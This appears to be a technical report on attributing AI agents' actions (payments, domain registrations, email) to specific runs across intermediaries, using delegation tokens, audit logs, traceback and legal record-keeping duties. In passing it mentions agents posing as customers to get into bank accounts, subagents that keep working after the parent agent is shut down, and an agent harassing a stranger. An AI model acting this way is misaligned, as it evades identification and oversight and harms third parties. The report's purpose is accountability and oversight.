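| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents, according to Mills's sources; a spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms" |
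| Citi | Doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but allows read-only access through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents, and tells customers who share their credentials that they are responsible for the resulting activity |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, and is developing read-only connections |

Schwab's figure counts only the attempts that the company recognised. Like the firm's 400 clean accounts, it provides little information about any agents that the company mistook for customers.

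Like an API key that all 40 runs use, a shared password doesn't show an investigator whether the customer or the agent logged in. The bank can supply the time, network address and device details of the log-in, and the agent's provider may have a record of a tool call at the same moment. A read-only connection through an approved provider is easier to trace because the bank can record it separately from the customer's own log-ins. Bank of America's warning is about who is responsible for a transfer. To find out who made it, an investigator still has to look at the session.

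### Services that detect and verify agents

Several companies sell help with this. Socure, an identity-verification company, launched a product called Agent Intelligence on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents* (2026), it has three parts:

- **Agent Detection**, already available, looks for signs of an agent in a session, whether or not the agent identifies itself. It gives a confidence score rather than a yes or no, because a person and an agent can take turns in one session.
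- **Agent TrustScore**, in testing with customers, rates the agent's identity, its permission for the action and the risk.
- **Agent Credential**, planned for the second quarter of 2027, will be a signed credential that links an agent to a verified person or business. Any website will be able to check it without contacting Socure.

Socure says that in laboratory tests it identified named consumer agents, including Meta's Muse, with near-perfect accuracy, using about 700 behavioural variables. Detection is harder in real traffic, partly because agents may be rare there. Suppose one bank session in 1,000 involves an agent, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of agents and 99% of people. In a million sessions, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 agents and 9,990 of the 999,000 people, so only about 9% of the flagged sessions would involve an agent. That might be enough to justify asking the user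 an extra question, but it would be poor evidence that an agent made a particular transfer.

The planned credential would be much better evidence for agents that carry it, but its adoption is up to operators, and one who wants to stay anonymous, like MJ Rathbun's operator, has little reason to adopt it. The same applies to Poppy, a protocol that Meta is developing with the customer-service company Sierra so that personal agents can identify themselves to businesses.

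Some privacy features would make tracing across companies harder. Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding* describes a system from Indicio in which a customer shares only the details a task requires, and each business gets a connection that nobody can link to the customer's other relationships. This prevents businesses from tracking the customer from one shop to the next. But if an agent opened accounts at a registrar, a web host and a bank, the three companies couldn't use those connections to discover that they had the same customer.

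## What fails when the agent works through intermediaries?

When an agent passes work to somebody else, the final record usually contains the name of whoever finished the job. An intermediary is anyone between the run and that record, such as another agent, a payment company, a reseller or a hired person. Intermediaries tend to use their own cards, keys and addresses, so even a complete register of the run's credentials may contain nothing that matches the record.

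| Intermediary | Name in the final record | What goes missing | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent of the same operator | The operator's | The number of the run that started it | The operator |
| Another company's agent | Usually that company's | The run's card, key and references | The other company |
| Payment router or reseller | The router's or reseller's | Which purchase each payment covers | The router or reseller |
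| Hired person | The person's | Every identifier issued to the run | The person, and the marketplace that arranged the job |

**A subagent** is a helper agent that a run starts. If run 12's subagent changes a domain's settings through the firm's account, the firm holds all the evidence and only has to log which run started the subagent. Tracing a change is harder when one subagent serves all 40 runs and its log doesn't show which run each task was for. Subagents can also keep working after somebody shuts down the agent that started them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing the shutdown signal on to them and giving each one a time limit.

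**Another company's agent** might buy the domain through its own company's registrar account. That company's log should contain both run 12's request and the resulting order, and may be the only record that has both. If the agent's reply to run 12 included the domain name or order number, the firm can link the request to the order from its own log.

When a firm buys a domain through a reseller, the registrar's customer is the reseller, and the registrar may never have heard of the firm. Similarly, a payment router appears as the payer for purchases that other people's agents made.

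**A hired person** uses their own accounts and may choose what to buy and when. They also have to remember to copy a reference into every request, which software can do automatically.

### Tokens that contain the whole chain

Access tokens can record who is acting for whom. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes a standard way for software to trade a token it has received for a new one that works with the next service. Suppose an employee sets run 12 a task, and run 12 passes part of it to a subagent called dns-3. The new token could contain:

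```
{
  "sub": "employee@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "dns-3",
    "act": { "sub": "run-12" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the person everyone is acting for. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and each `act` nested inside it identifies an earlier one. A registrar that logged all three values would have the subagent, the run and the employee in one record.

Jones calls this delegation. With impersonation, by contrast, the new token identifies only the employee, so the registrar can't tell dns-3 from the employee, and an investigator could easily blame the wrong one. The system that issues the token decides whether to include the actors. Services must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so they have little reason to log them.

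The chain breaks if an intermediary uses a new credential of its own. The registrar's record then starts with the intermediary, and only the intermediary's log can show which incoming request led to the order. Even after a proper token exchange, dns-3's token may still work once the firm cancels run 12's, because the standard doesn't require cancelling the first token to cancel the second.

Two Internet-Drafts from June 2026 would make the chain more reliable. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token issuer alone writes the `act` history, without proof from the agents that passed the work on. The draft adds a record of each handover, with the two agents, the time and, optionally, the limits that applied. The issuer must sign each record, and the agent handing over the work should sign it too. Another field can refer to the original authorisation,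 for example through an audit log entry. If the firm pointed this field at run 12's log, the token could carry the reference.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identifier that the issuer creates when a workflow starts and preserves through every later exchange. If an operator started one workflow per run, this identifier would be very close to a run number. Companies could choose to show the next service the full chain of actors, part of it or only the current actor. Hiding the earlier actors protects business relationships, but an investigator then needs help from whoever holds the full history.

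Both drafts work best when each agent passes the task to only one other agent. Liu and colleagues cover only these linear chains. Prasad and colleagues allow a workflow to branch, but auditors must then reconstruct the branches from separate tokens. Signed proofs are also useful only if someone keeps them.

Companies would also have to agree on a format. McGuinness (2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*) notes that existing standards provide the components but no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. An IETF working group has adopted a related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), so the work has at least moved beyond individual proposals.

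### How quickly a chain breaks

Suppose each handover keeps the link to the run with probability *p*, and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. A chain of *n* handovers then survives with this probability:

P(chain survives) = *p*ⁿ

If each handover works 90% of the time, a chain of five stays intact only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To keep 95% of such chains intact, each handover would have to work about 99% of the time.

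Real failures may not be independent. If five companies use the same logging software, and it discards references in an unusual format, the same chains could fail at all five. If each handover breaks 10% of chains, the share that survives all five could be anywhere from 50%, if each handover breaks a different 10%, to 90%, if they all break the same 10%.

It seems more likely that some companies keep good records and others don't. Suppose half of all chains pass through companies that keep the link 99% of the time, and the other half through companies that keep it 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, but after five handovers the link is intact in about 95% of the first group and 35% of the second, or 65% overall. An operator would learn more by sending a few test orders through each intermediary than by estimating an average.

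If only one link is missing, the firm can work forward from the run while somebody else works backward from the record, and times and amounts may be enough to connect what they find. The Hugging Face and OpenAI investigations were connected in a similar way, partly through a storage account at a third company. Two missing links are much worse, because the company between them may be unknown to both sides.

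### Pooled payments

A payment router may combine purchases from many customers into one payment. Suppose a router pays a registrar $1,128 on Monday for 100 domains at $11.28 each. Runs 12 and 27 ordered one domain each, and other firms' agents ordered the remaining 98. The bank's record contains the router's name and the total.

The firm can't divide this payment into its purchases by searching all 40 logs, because most of the purchases are in logs it can't see. It needs the router's ledger, which should list each purchase with the customer, the run's reference, the order number and the payment that settled it. Hodge notes that some x402 services also settle several purchases in one payment, and that payments for AI services moved to an agent-payment router in mid-2026.

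The firm can ask for its own lines without seeing other customers' purchases. Someone with the whole ledger can also check that the lines add up to the payment after fees and refunds, but this won't catch every mistake. If the router has swapped the references for runs 12 and 27, the total will still be $1,128. Comparing the domain names with the two trajectories would reveal the error.

Prepaid balances cause a different problem, because one run can trigger a card charge that pays for other runs' purchases. Suppose the firm's balance with the router is $55, and the router automatically adds $500 whenever it falls below $50. Run 12 spends $11.28, which leaves $43.72, and a $500 charge appears on the firm's card seconds later. That money will pay for later purchases by any of the 40 runs. If the firm counts the whole charge as run 12's spending, it will overstate that run's spending by $488.72.

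### How phone companies trace illegal calls

The US telephone industry has a working system for tracing through intermediaries. A call may pass through several carriers, each of which knows which carrier handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, coordinates the search. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress from the US communications regulator, explains the process:

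1. The group receives details of a suspicious call from a credible source, such as a carrier, an enforcement agency or a business that the caller impersonated.
2. It notifies the carrier that delivered the call.
3. That carrier looks up who handed it the call and enters the answer in a shared portal.
4. The next carrier does the same, and so on until the search reaches the carrier where the call started or a dead end.

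No identifier has to survive the whole journey. Each carrier only has to keep a record of its neighbour and answer when somebody asks.

Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each carrier in a call's path. Since January 2024, carriers have had to answer a request to trace a call within 24 hours. According to the rule's notice in the Federal Register (2023), the 24 hours don't start outside business hours and don't include weekends or public holidays. Five carriers that each used the full time could take a working week. The notice also warns that carriers keep call records for different lengths of time, so one slow carrier can delay a search until another has deleted its records.

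Most searches seem to be faster than that. In *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* (2025), Bercu told a Senate committee that finding an illegal caller used to take law enforcement months and now often takes hours. He runs the traceback group, so he has an interest in presenting it well, but the shared portal and the deadline make the shorter time plausible.

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports 5,014 US tracebacks in 2024, of which 3,606 concerned suspected illegal robocalls. The robocall searches took an average of 4.9 steps, close to the five handovers in the example above. The group doesn't report what share of searches reached the caller, so its figures don't give a value for *p*. Failures don't seem to be independent, because 77 carriers had each failed to respond to at least three requests.

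A completed robocall traceback normally ends at the carrier where the call started and that carrier's customer. In 2024, the carrier warned the caller or cut them off in 69% of completed tracebacks, down from 84% in 2023. The customer may not have made the call, though. In about 7% of completed tracebacks, carriers said that somebody had broken into a customer's system or account and used it.

Other searches end at shell companies or at businesses posing as real carriers, according to Bercu. Some carriers also say they can't find the call on their networks. The group now places responsibility on the carrier that named the impostor or uncooperative company, which gives carriers a reason to check whom they do business with.

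The last carrier's apparent location isn't always reliable either. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that fewer than 10% of tracebacks ended abroad in 2025, compared with about half in 2020, but these figures depend on where carriers say they are based. Signed caller ID can help investigators, and *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) says the group collects the signature data at every step. However, TransNexus reports that the originating carrier had signed the call in only 65% of tracebacks, and that some signers weren't in the call's path.

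The same method could work for agents, since a registrar can identify its reseller and the reseller can identify its customer. But without a shared portal or a deadline, the firm would have to approach each company separately, much as investigators once had to with carriers. The phone system also traces only suspected illegal calls, so it doesn't set a precedent for investigating an ordinary $11.28 purchase. Even if a traceback reached the firm's account, the firm would still need its own log to find the run.

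### Logs that cover several agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends execution-chain logs, which record each agent's actions, handovers and intermediate results so that an investigator can reconstruct the sequence. It describes three ways in which the search for the responsible agent can fail:

- The record is incomplete.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to find.
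- No step was decisive, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

Better logs can help when records are missing or steps are hard to find, but they can't reveal a decisive step if there wasn't one. Suppose one subagent shortlists domain names, another compares prices and a third buys the cheapest, which happens to resemble a competitor's brand. The third subagent placed the order, but an accurate explanation of the purchase includes all three.

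For cases involving several companies, the report recommends a shared way to verify identities, a shared log that reveals tampering, and signed records from each company of what its own agents did. It cautions that signing a record only commits a company to its version of events.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each record their own part. Requests would carry a shared context with a trace identifier, references to earlier events, and the identities of the actor and the person or organisation it acts for. W3C's trace headers could be a starting point but would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permission.

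The draft keeps the audit store separate from the agent because an agent's record of itself isn't strong evidence for an outsider. Services would also record the requests they receive instead of relying on the agent's description of them. But if any company drops the shared context, the firm faces the *p*ⁿ problem again.

Identifiers for each agent instance have similar limits. They work within the firm and between companies that have agreed to preserve them. On the open internet, the firm may not even know who is behind the agent it is dealing with.

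For now, it makes sense to use both methods. An operator can send a reference along the whole chain where companies will pass it on, and also log each neighbour's name and order number. If the reference disappears at the third company, the operator can still start by asking the first.

### A freelancer registers the domain

Suppose run 12 pays a freelancer $60 through an online marketplace to choose and register a domain for a candle shop. The freelancer buys one for $11.28 with their own card and registrar account.

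| Record | Name on the account | Link to run 12 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 card charge | The firm's | Run 12's virtual card |
| Job on the marketplace | The firm's and the freelancer's | Job number in run 12's log |
| Domain registration | The freelancer's | None |
| $11.28 charge | The freelancer's | None |

The $11.28 charge never appears on the firm's statement. If someone complains about the domain, the registrar's records lead to the freelancer, whose marketplace messages lead to the firm. The job number or the $60 charge then leads to run 12.

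The firm may be able to skip most of these steps by searching its trajectories for the domain name. But run 12 didn't choose the name, so its original request won't contain it. The name will be in the trajectory only if the freelancer reported it before the run ended. Otherwise the freelancer's message may be unread in the firm's marketplace account, which the firm should search too.

It makes sense to say that a run caused an action if the action wouldn't have happened without the run and was part of the work requested in it. By this test, run 12 caused the candle shop's registration, even though a person placed the order. The second condition is needed because the first is too broad on its own. If the freelancer noticed a discount while doing the job and bought a second domain for a hobby, that purchase wouldn't have happened without run 12 either. But it wasn't part of the requested work,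 so the run didn't cause it.

The test can also be too narrow. If runs 12 and 27 both ask the freelancer to renew the same domain, neither run passes the test, because the other request alone would have led to the renewal. The firm should record both runs as causes.

The freelancer may also have made some of the choices in work recorded as "caused by run 12". If someone complains that the domain name copies another company's brand, the firm needs to know whether the run suggested the name or the freelancer thought of it. The job description and messages can show this, so the register entry should include the job number, the freelancer, the domain and who chose the name.

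The firm should also ask for the registrar's receipt when the freelancer delivers the domain. The freelancer's registrar account may contain domains for a dozen other clients, so an investigator who has only the account name could wrongly attribute all of them to run 12.

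## Who holds the records, and who may connect them?

The records that need to be joined usually belong to different parties, as with the candle shop's domain. Whether anyone connects them depends on who can get each record and whether it still exists.

### Who can ask for which record

| Who is asking | Payment | Domain | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own statements, authorisations and disputes | Its own orders and account log | Its own mailboxes, sign-ins and API logs |
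| Model provider | Only details that passed through the model | Only the order as the model wrote it | Only the text the model wrote |
| Bank, registrar or mail provider | Its own entry, plus any explanation from the customer | The same | The same |
| Harmed stranger | Charges to their own card | The public lookup, and a request to the registrar for hidden details | Their own copy, with the full header |
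| Investigator with legal powers | The bank's and the shop's records | The registrar's and the host's records | Account details and, usually with stronger authority, the text |

The operator can read most of these records without anyone's permission because it is the customer. But if run 12 opened an account under an invented name, the operator would have trouble proving that the account was its own, and a careful provider would refuse to hand over the data.

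A stranger can ask the registrar for the domain holder's details, but the registrar can refuse. The firm doesn't have to show the stranger its logs either. In the EU, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which might include the part of run 27's trajectory with the stranger's name and address. Otherwise the stranger may have to sue and ask a court to order disclosure.

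An investigator with legal powers can compel each company in turn to hand over its records, but has to know which company to ask. The legal order required also depends on the type of data. In the US, a subpoena can be enough to get the name on an email account, while police generally need a warrant for the text of the messages.

### How long both records exist

Suppose run 12 bought its domain through Cloudflare on 2 March 2026, and the firm deletes trajectories after 90 days.

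| Record or deadline | Period | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12's trajectory | 90 days, by the firm's choice | 31 May 2026 |
| Time to dispute the card charge | Commonly about 120 days | 30 June 2026 |
| Cloudflare's audit log entry | 18 months | 2 September 2027 |
| Registrar's data for transfer disputes | At least 15 months after it stops managing the domain | Depends on the domain |

If a complaint arrives in mid-June, Cloudflare's log will still show the token "run-12", and the firm can still use the credential register to identify the run. But the instructions will be gone, so the firm won't be able to show why the run bought the domain. It could still dispute the charge, but without its best evidence.

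Trajectories contain customers' names, addresses and messages, and data protection law often requires companies to delete such data when they no longer need it. The firm therefore may not be able to keep whole trajectories for as long as the outside records last. As a compromise, it could keep the register and the steps that bought, registered or sent something, and delete the rest sooner. Once a dispute over a run looks likely, the firm should stop automatically deleting that run's records.

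### A log that the operator can't secretly rewrite

Outsiders also have reason for caution because the operator can edit its own trajectories. If the firm had told run 12 to copy a competitor's brand, it could remove that instruction before showing anyone the log. A hash chain alone doesn't prevent this, because the firm could rebuild the chain after editing the log, as a registrar could under AGTP.

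Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes giving the records to an independent custodian. SCITT is an IETF design for registering signed statements with a service that can't quietly change them later. For run 12's domain order, the process would be:

1. The firm's software creates a record of the order. It includes the agent, the session, the time, the tool calls, and hashes of the agent's input and output.
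2. The software adds a sequence number and a hash that depends on the previous record, then signs the result.
3. The custodian checks the signature, the sequence number, the previous hash and the times. It rejects a record that the software captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it.
4. The custodian adds the record to a list from which it can't delete anything, and returns a signed receipt.

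The hash in step 2 is:

chain_hashₙ = SHA-256(content_hashₙ, chain_hashₙ₋₁, time of the action, agent identifier)

An auditor can later recompute the hashes, verify the firm's signature and look for missing record numbers. If the firm has edited record 58, the record's new hash won't match the one on the custodian's receipt. The auditor needs only the record, the previous hash and the firm's public key, so the firm can't block the check by refusing to help.

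The format suits tracing fairly well. The session identifier could hold the run number, and a field for references from other systems could hold the registrar's order number. However, the operator has to plan how it assigns agent identifiers, because each identifier has its own chain of records. If 40 copies of an agent shared one identifier, they would have to add their records one at a time.

The custodian's copy contains hashes of the input and output, with optional summaries, and a hash of the model's reasoning if the operator includes one. It can't replace the trajectory, because nobody can recover the original text from it if the firm deletes that text. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, urged Congress to require more and recommended preserving agents' chain of thought,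 the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

### What an intact log can't show

If the firm's software never creates a record of the domain order, the next action gets the next number, and the auditor finds no gap between records 57 and 58. Emirdag argues that missing numbers or odd times would reveal a suppressed record, but this works only if the software had already numbered it. An operator could also stop submitting records after number 57, and everything up to that point would still pass.

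Reconciling the custodian's list with the registrar's records is therefore a better test for omissions, though it still misses accounts that nobody knows about.

As with any signed record, the contents can be false from the start. The custodian's timestamp shows that the record existed by 09:13, but the operator supplied the time of the action, which could also be false.

The design also requires the custodian to be independent. Its guarantees would disappear if the firm ran the custodian itself, and Emirdag acknowledges that a firm and a custodian working together could invent or suppress evidence. A custodian that depends on operators for its fees might also be reluctant to question them.

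Emirdag's draft also has a weakness in how it handles personal data. For payments and some other actions, the operator must redact at least one field and leave a hash of the original value, but the draft doesn't require the operator to add random data to the value before hashing it. If the value is a ten-digit phone number, someone with the record could hash all 10 billion possibilities on a modern graphics card in under a minute and find the match.

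The draft is an early version (00), published in April 2026 with an expiry date of 15 October. Its author works for VERIDIC, which publishes the record format the draft builds on.

### The privacy objection

An identifier that helps an investigator join records also helps companies track a person. If somebody's agent orders medicine, contacts a divorce lawyer and buys a gift under the same identifier, the three companies could combine their files without knowing whose agent it was. Once the gift shop had a delivery address, they could link the whole profile to a named person.

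With Luitel's short-lived task references, the pharmacy and the lawyer would receive different values, each visible only to the companies involved in that task. The companies could still link the tasks if the person used the same card or email address for both, but an operator would prevent that by giving each run its own card and email alias.

An operator that only needs to connect the records itself can go further by giving each company a different reference and listing them all in its register. The registrar and the web host then couldn't match their records of run 12 with each other, but the operator could match both to the run. The drawback is that an investigator couldn't connect the two sets of records without the operator's register. A stranger harmed by an agent would still depend on its operator, who may be impossible to find or unwilling to help.

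### Dividing the link between two agencies

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system meant to work without the operator's cooperation. Companies can see that an agent belongs to a verified person, but not who that person is. Two government agencies each hold half of the link between the agent and the person. The paper's term for this is split-knowledge binding.

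Setting up an agent takes these steps:

1. The person proves their identity once, including a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry sends the State Information Center a confirmation and a reference number for that person. Any other organisation would get a different number for the same person.
3. The center issues the person a digital identifier without learning their name.
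4. The person installs the center's software and registers the agent's public key. The center issues a signed credential that links the key to the digital identifier.
5. When a service requires it, the agent uses the credential to prove that it belongs to a verified person. The service keeps a record of the proof.

If the agent later causes harm, a legal authority starts with the service's record, which identifies the agent. The authority orders the center to hand over the reference number for that agent, then orders the ministry to name the person with that number.

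| Holder | What it can look up | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Service that the agent used | The agent behind a request | The person |
| State Information Center | The reference number for an agent | The person's name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The name for a reference number | The agent |
| Legal authority, after both orders | The name for an agent | – |

A thief who copied one agency's database, or a dishonest employee at either agency, would get only half of the link, whereas a single database holding both halves would let them identify everyone in it.

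The main weakness is that both agencies belong to the same state. According to He and colleagues, Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both, and no technical control would stop an improper request. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check a complete trace. The system doesn't notify the person either.

They compare this with a cryptographic design in which several parties must use their keys together to reveal a name. They concede that the cryptographic design would resist abuse better, because it would prevent an improper trace unless enough of the parties took part. But those parties would probably be state appointees too, and a national system would have to manage and recover all their keys.

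Some privacy is lost even when nobody runs a trace. The center can see which agents belong to the same person, because those agents share a reference number. Each agent has a public identifier that stays the same everywhere, so companies can pool their records of it. An agent that books one household's appointments may reveal which household it works for.

The trace may also end at the wrong person. Since the identity check happens only once, somebody could pay a stranger to pass it and then register any number of agents in the stranger's name. Registration was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote, and some services accept unregistered agents. A victim can't use the system directly and has to persuade an authority to open a case.

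Like other forms of identity binding, the system can identify a person or company but not a specific run. Helper agents that share a parent's software also share its key, so their proofs look identical to the parent's.

| Design | What companies can link | Who can name the person | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting identifier | Everything the agent does | Any company that learns the name once | Companies not sharing data |
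| A reference for each task | Records of that task | The agent's provider | The provider's logs and cooperation |
| Split knowledge | Everything one agent does | A legal authority, through both agencies | Limits on the state's power to trace |

For an ordinary firm tracing its own purchases, task references are enough and reveal less. Split knowledge is for cases where the operator is hiding, and its value depends on how well courts restrain the authorities. He et al. don't judge how well China's courts do this. They helped build and run the system, which outsiders can't reproduce. Their paper was written before the launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and reports no data on the system's use.

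### What the law requires

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require some agents to keep records. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was pending when Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it that month.

The bill covers agents that consumers authorise to act for them on large online platforms, which the June draft defines as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent would have the same duties. This would help with tracing actions through intermediaries, which can break the chain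 of records.

The draft bill has two large gaps for tracing. Its record-keeping duty sets no minimum period, and it exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. A user whose agent harassed a stranger could therefore erase the evidence, and the duty gives the stranger no right to see the records. The bill probably wouldn't cover the $11.28 domain order, because few registrars have 50 million US customers.

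Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user, which is how agents got into the bank accounts that Mills reported on. The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an authenticated agent acts without permission. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, wrote that the draft relies on several things that weren't yet in place, including agent behaviour that consumers can understand.

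Another bill, which Senator Josh Hawley announced in late September, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. Courts would then need to know a run's instructions, since a trace that ended at the company or the account wouldn't show whether the company or the user was at fault. AI executives also signed a commitment at the White House that mentions controls and audits, but President Trump called it "morally binding", which is different from a legal duty to keep logs.

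EU law includes a duty to keep logs, but it doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that organisations using high-risk AI systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers of these systems have the same minimum, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cooley. Even then, an agent that buys domains for online shops would probably not count as high-risk.

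Older record-keeping rules apply to financial firms whether or not they use AI. Emirdag lists US rules that require securities firms to keep records for three or six years, and an EU rule that requires five. These rules would presumably cover a trade that an agent made, but not necessarily the reasoning behind it.

Technical standards are at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project at NIST, the US standards institute, in their February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how agents can log actions in a tamper-proof way and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, but they don't offer answers yet. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a November conference session, says NIST received over 600 formal responses and still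 describes the project as planned.

The project would focus on agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The firm could use the resulting guidance to identify run 12 on its own systems, but to the registrar that receives run 12's order, the agent is external.
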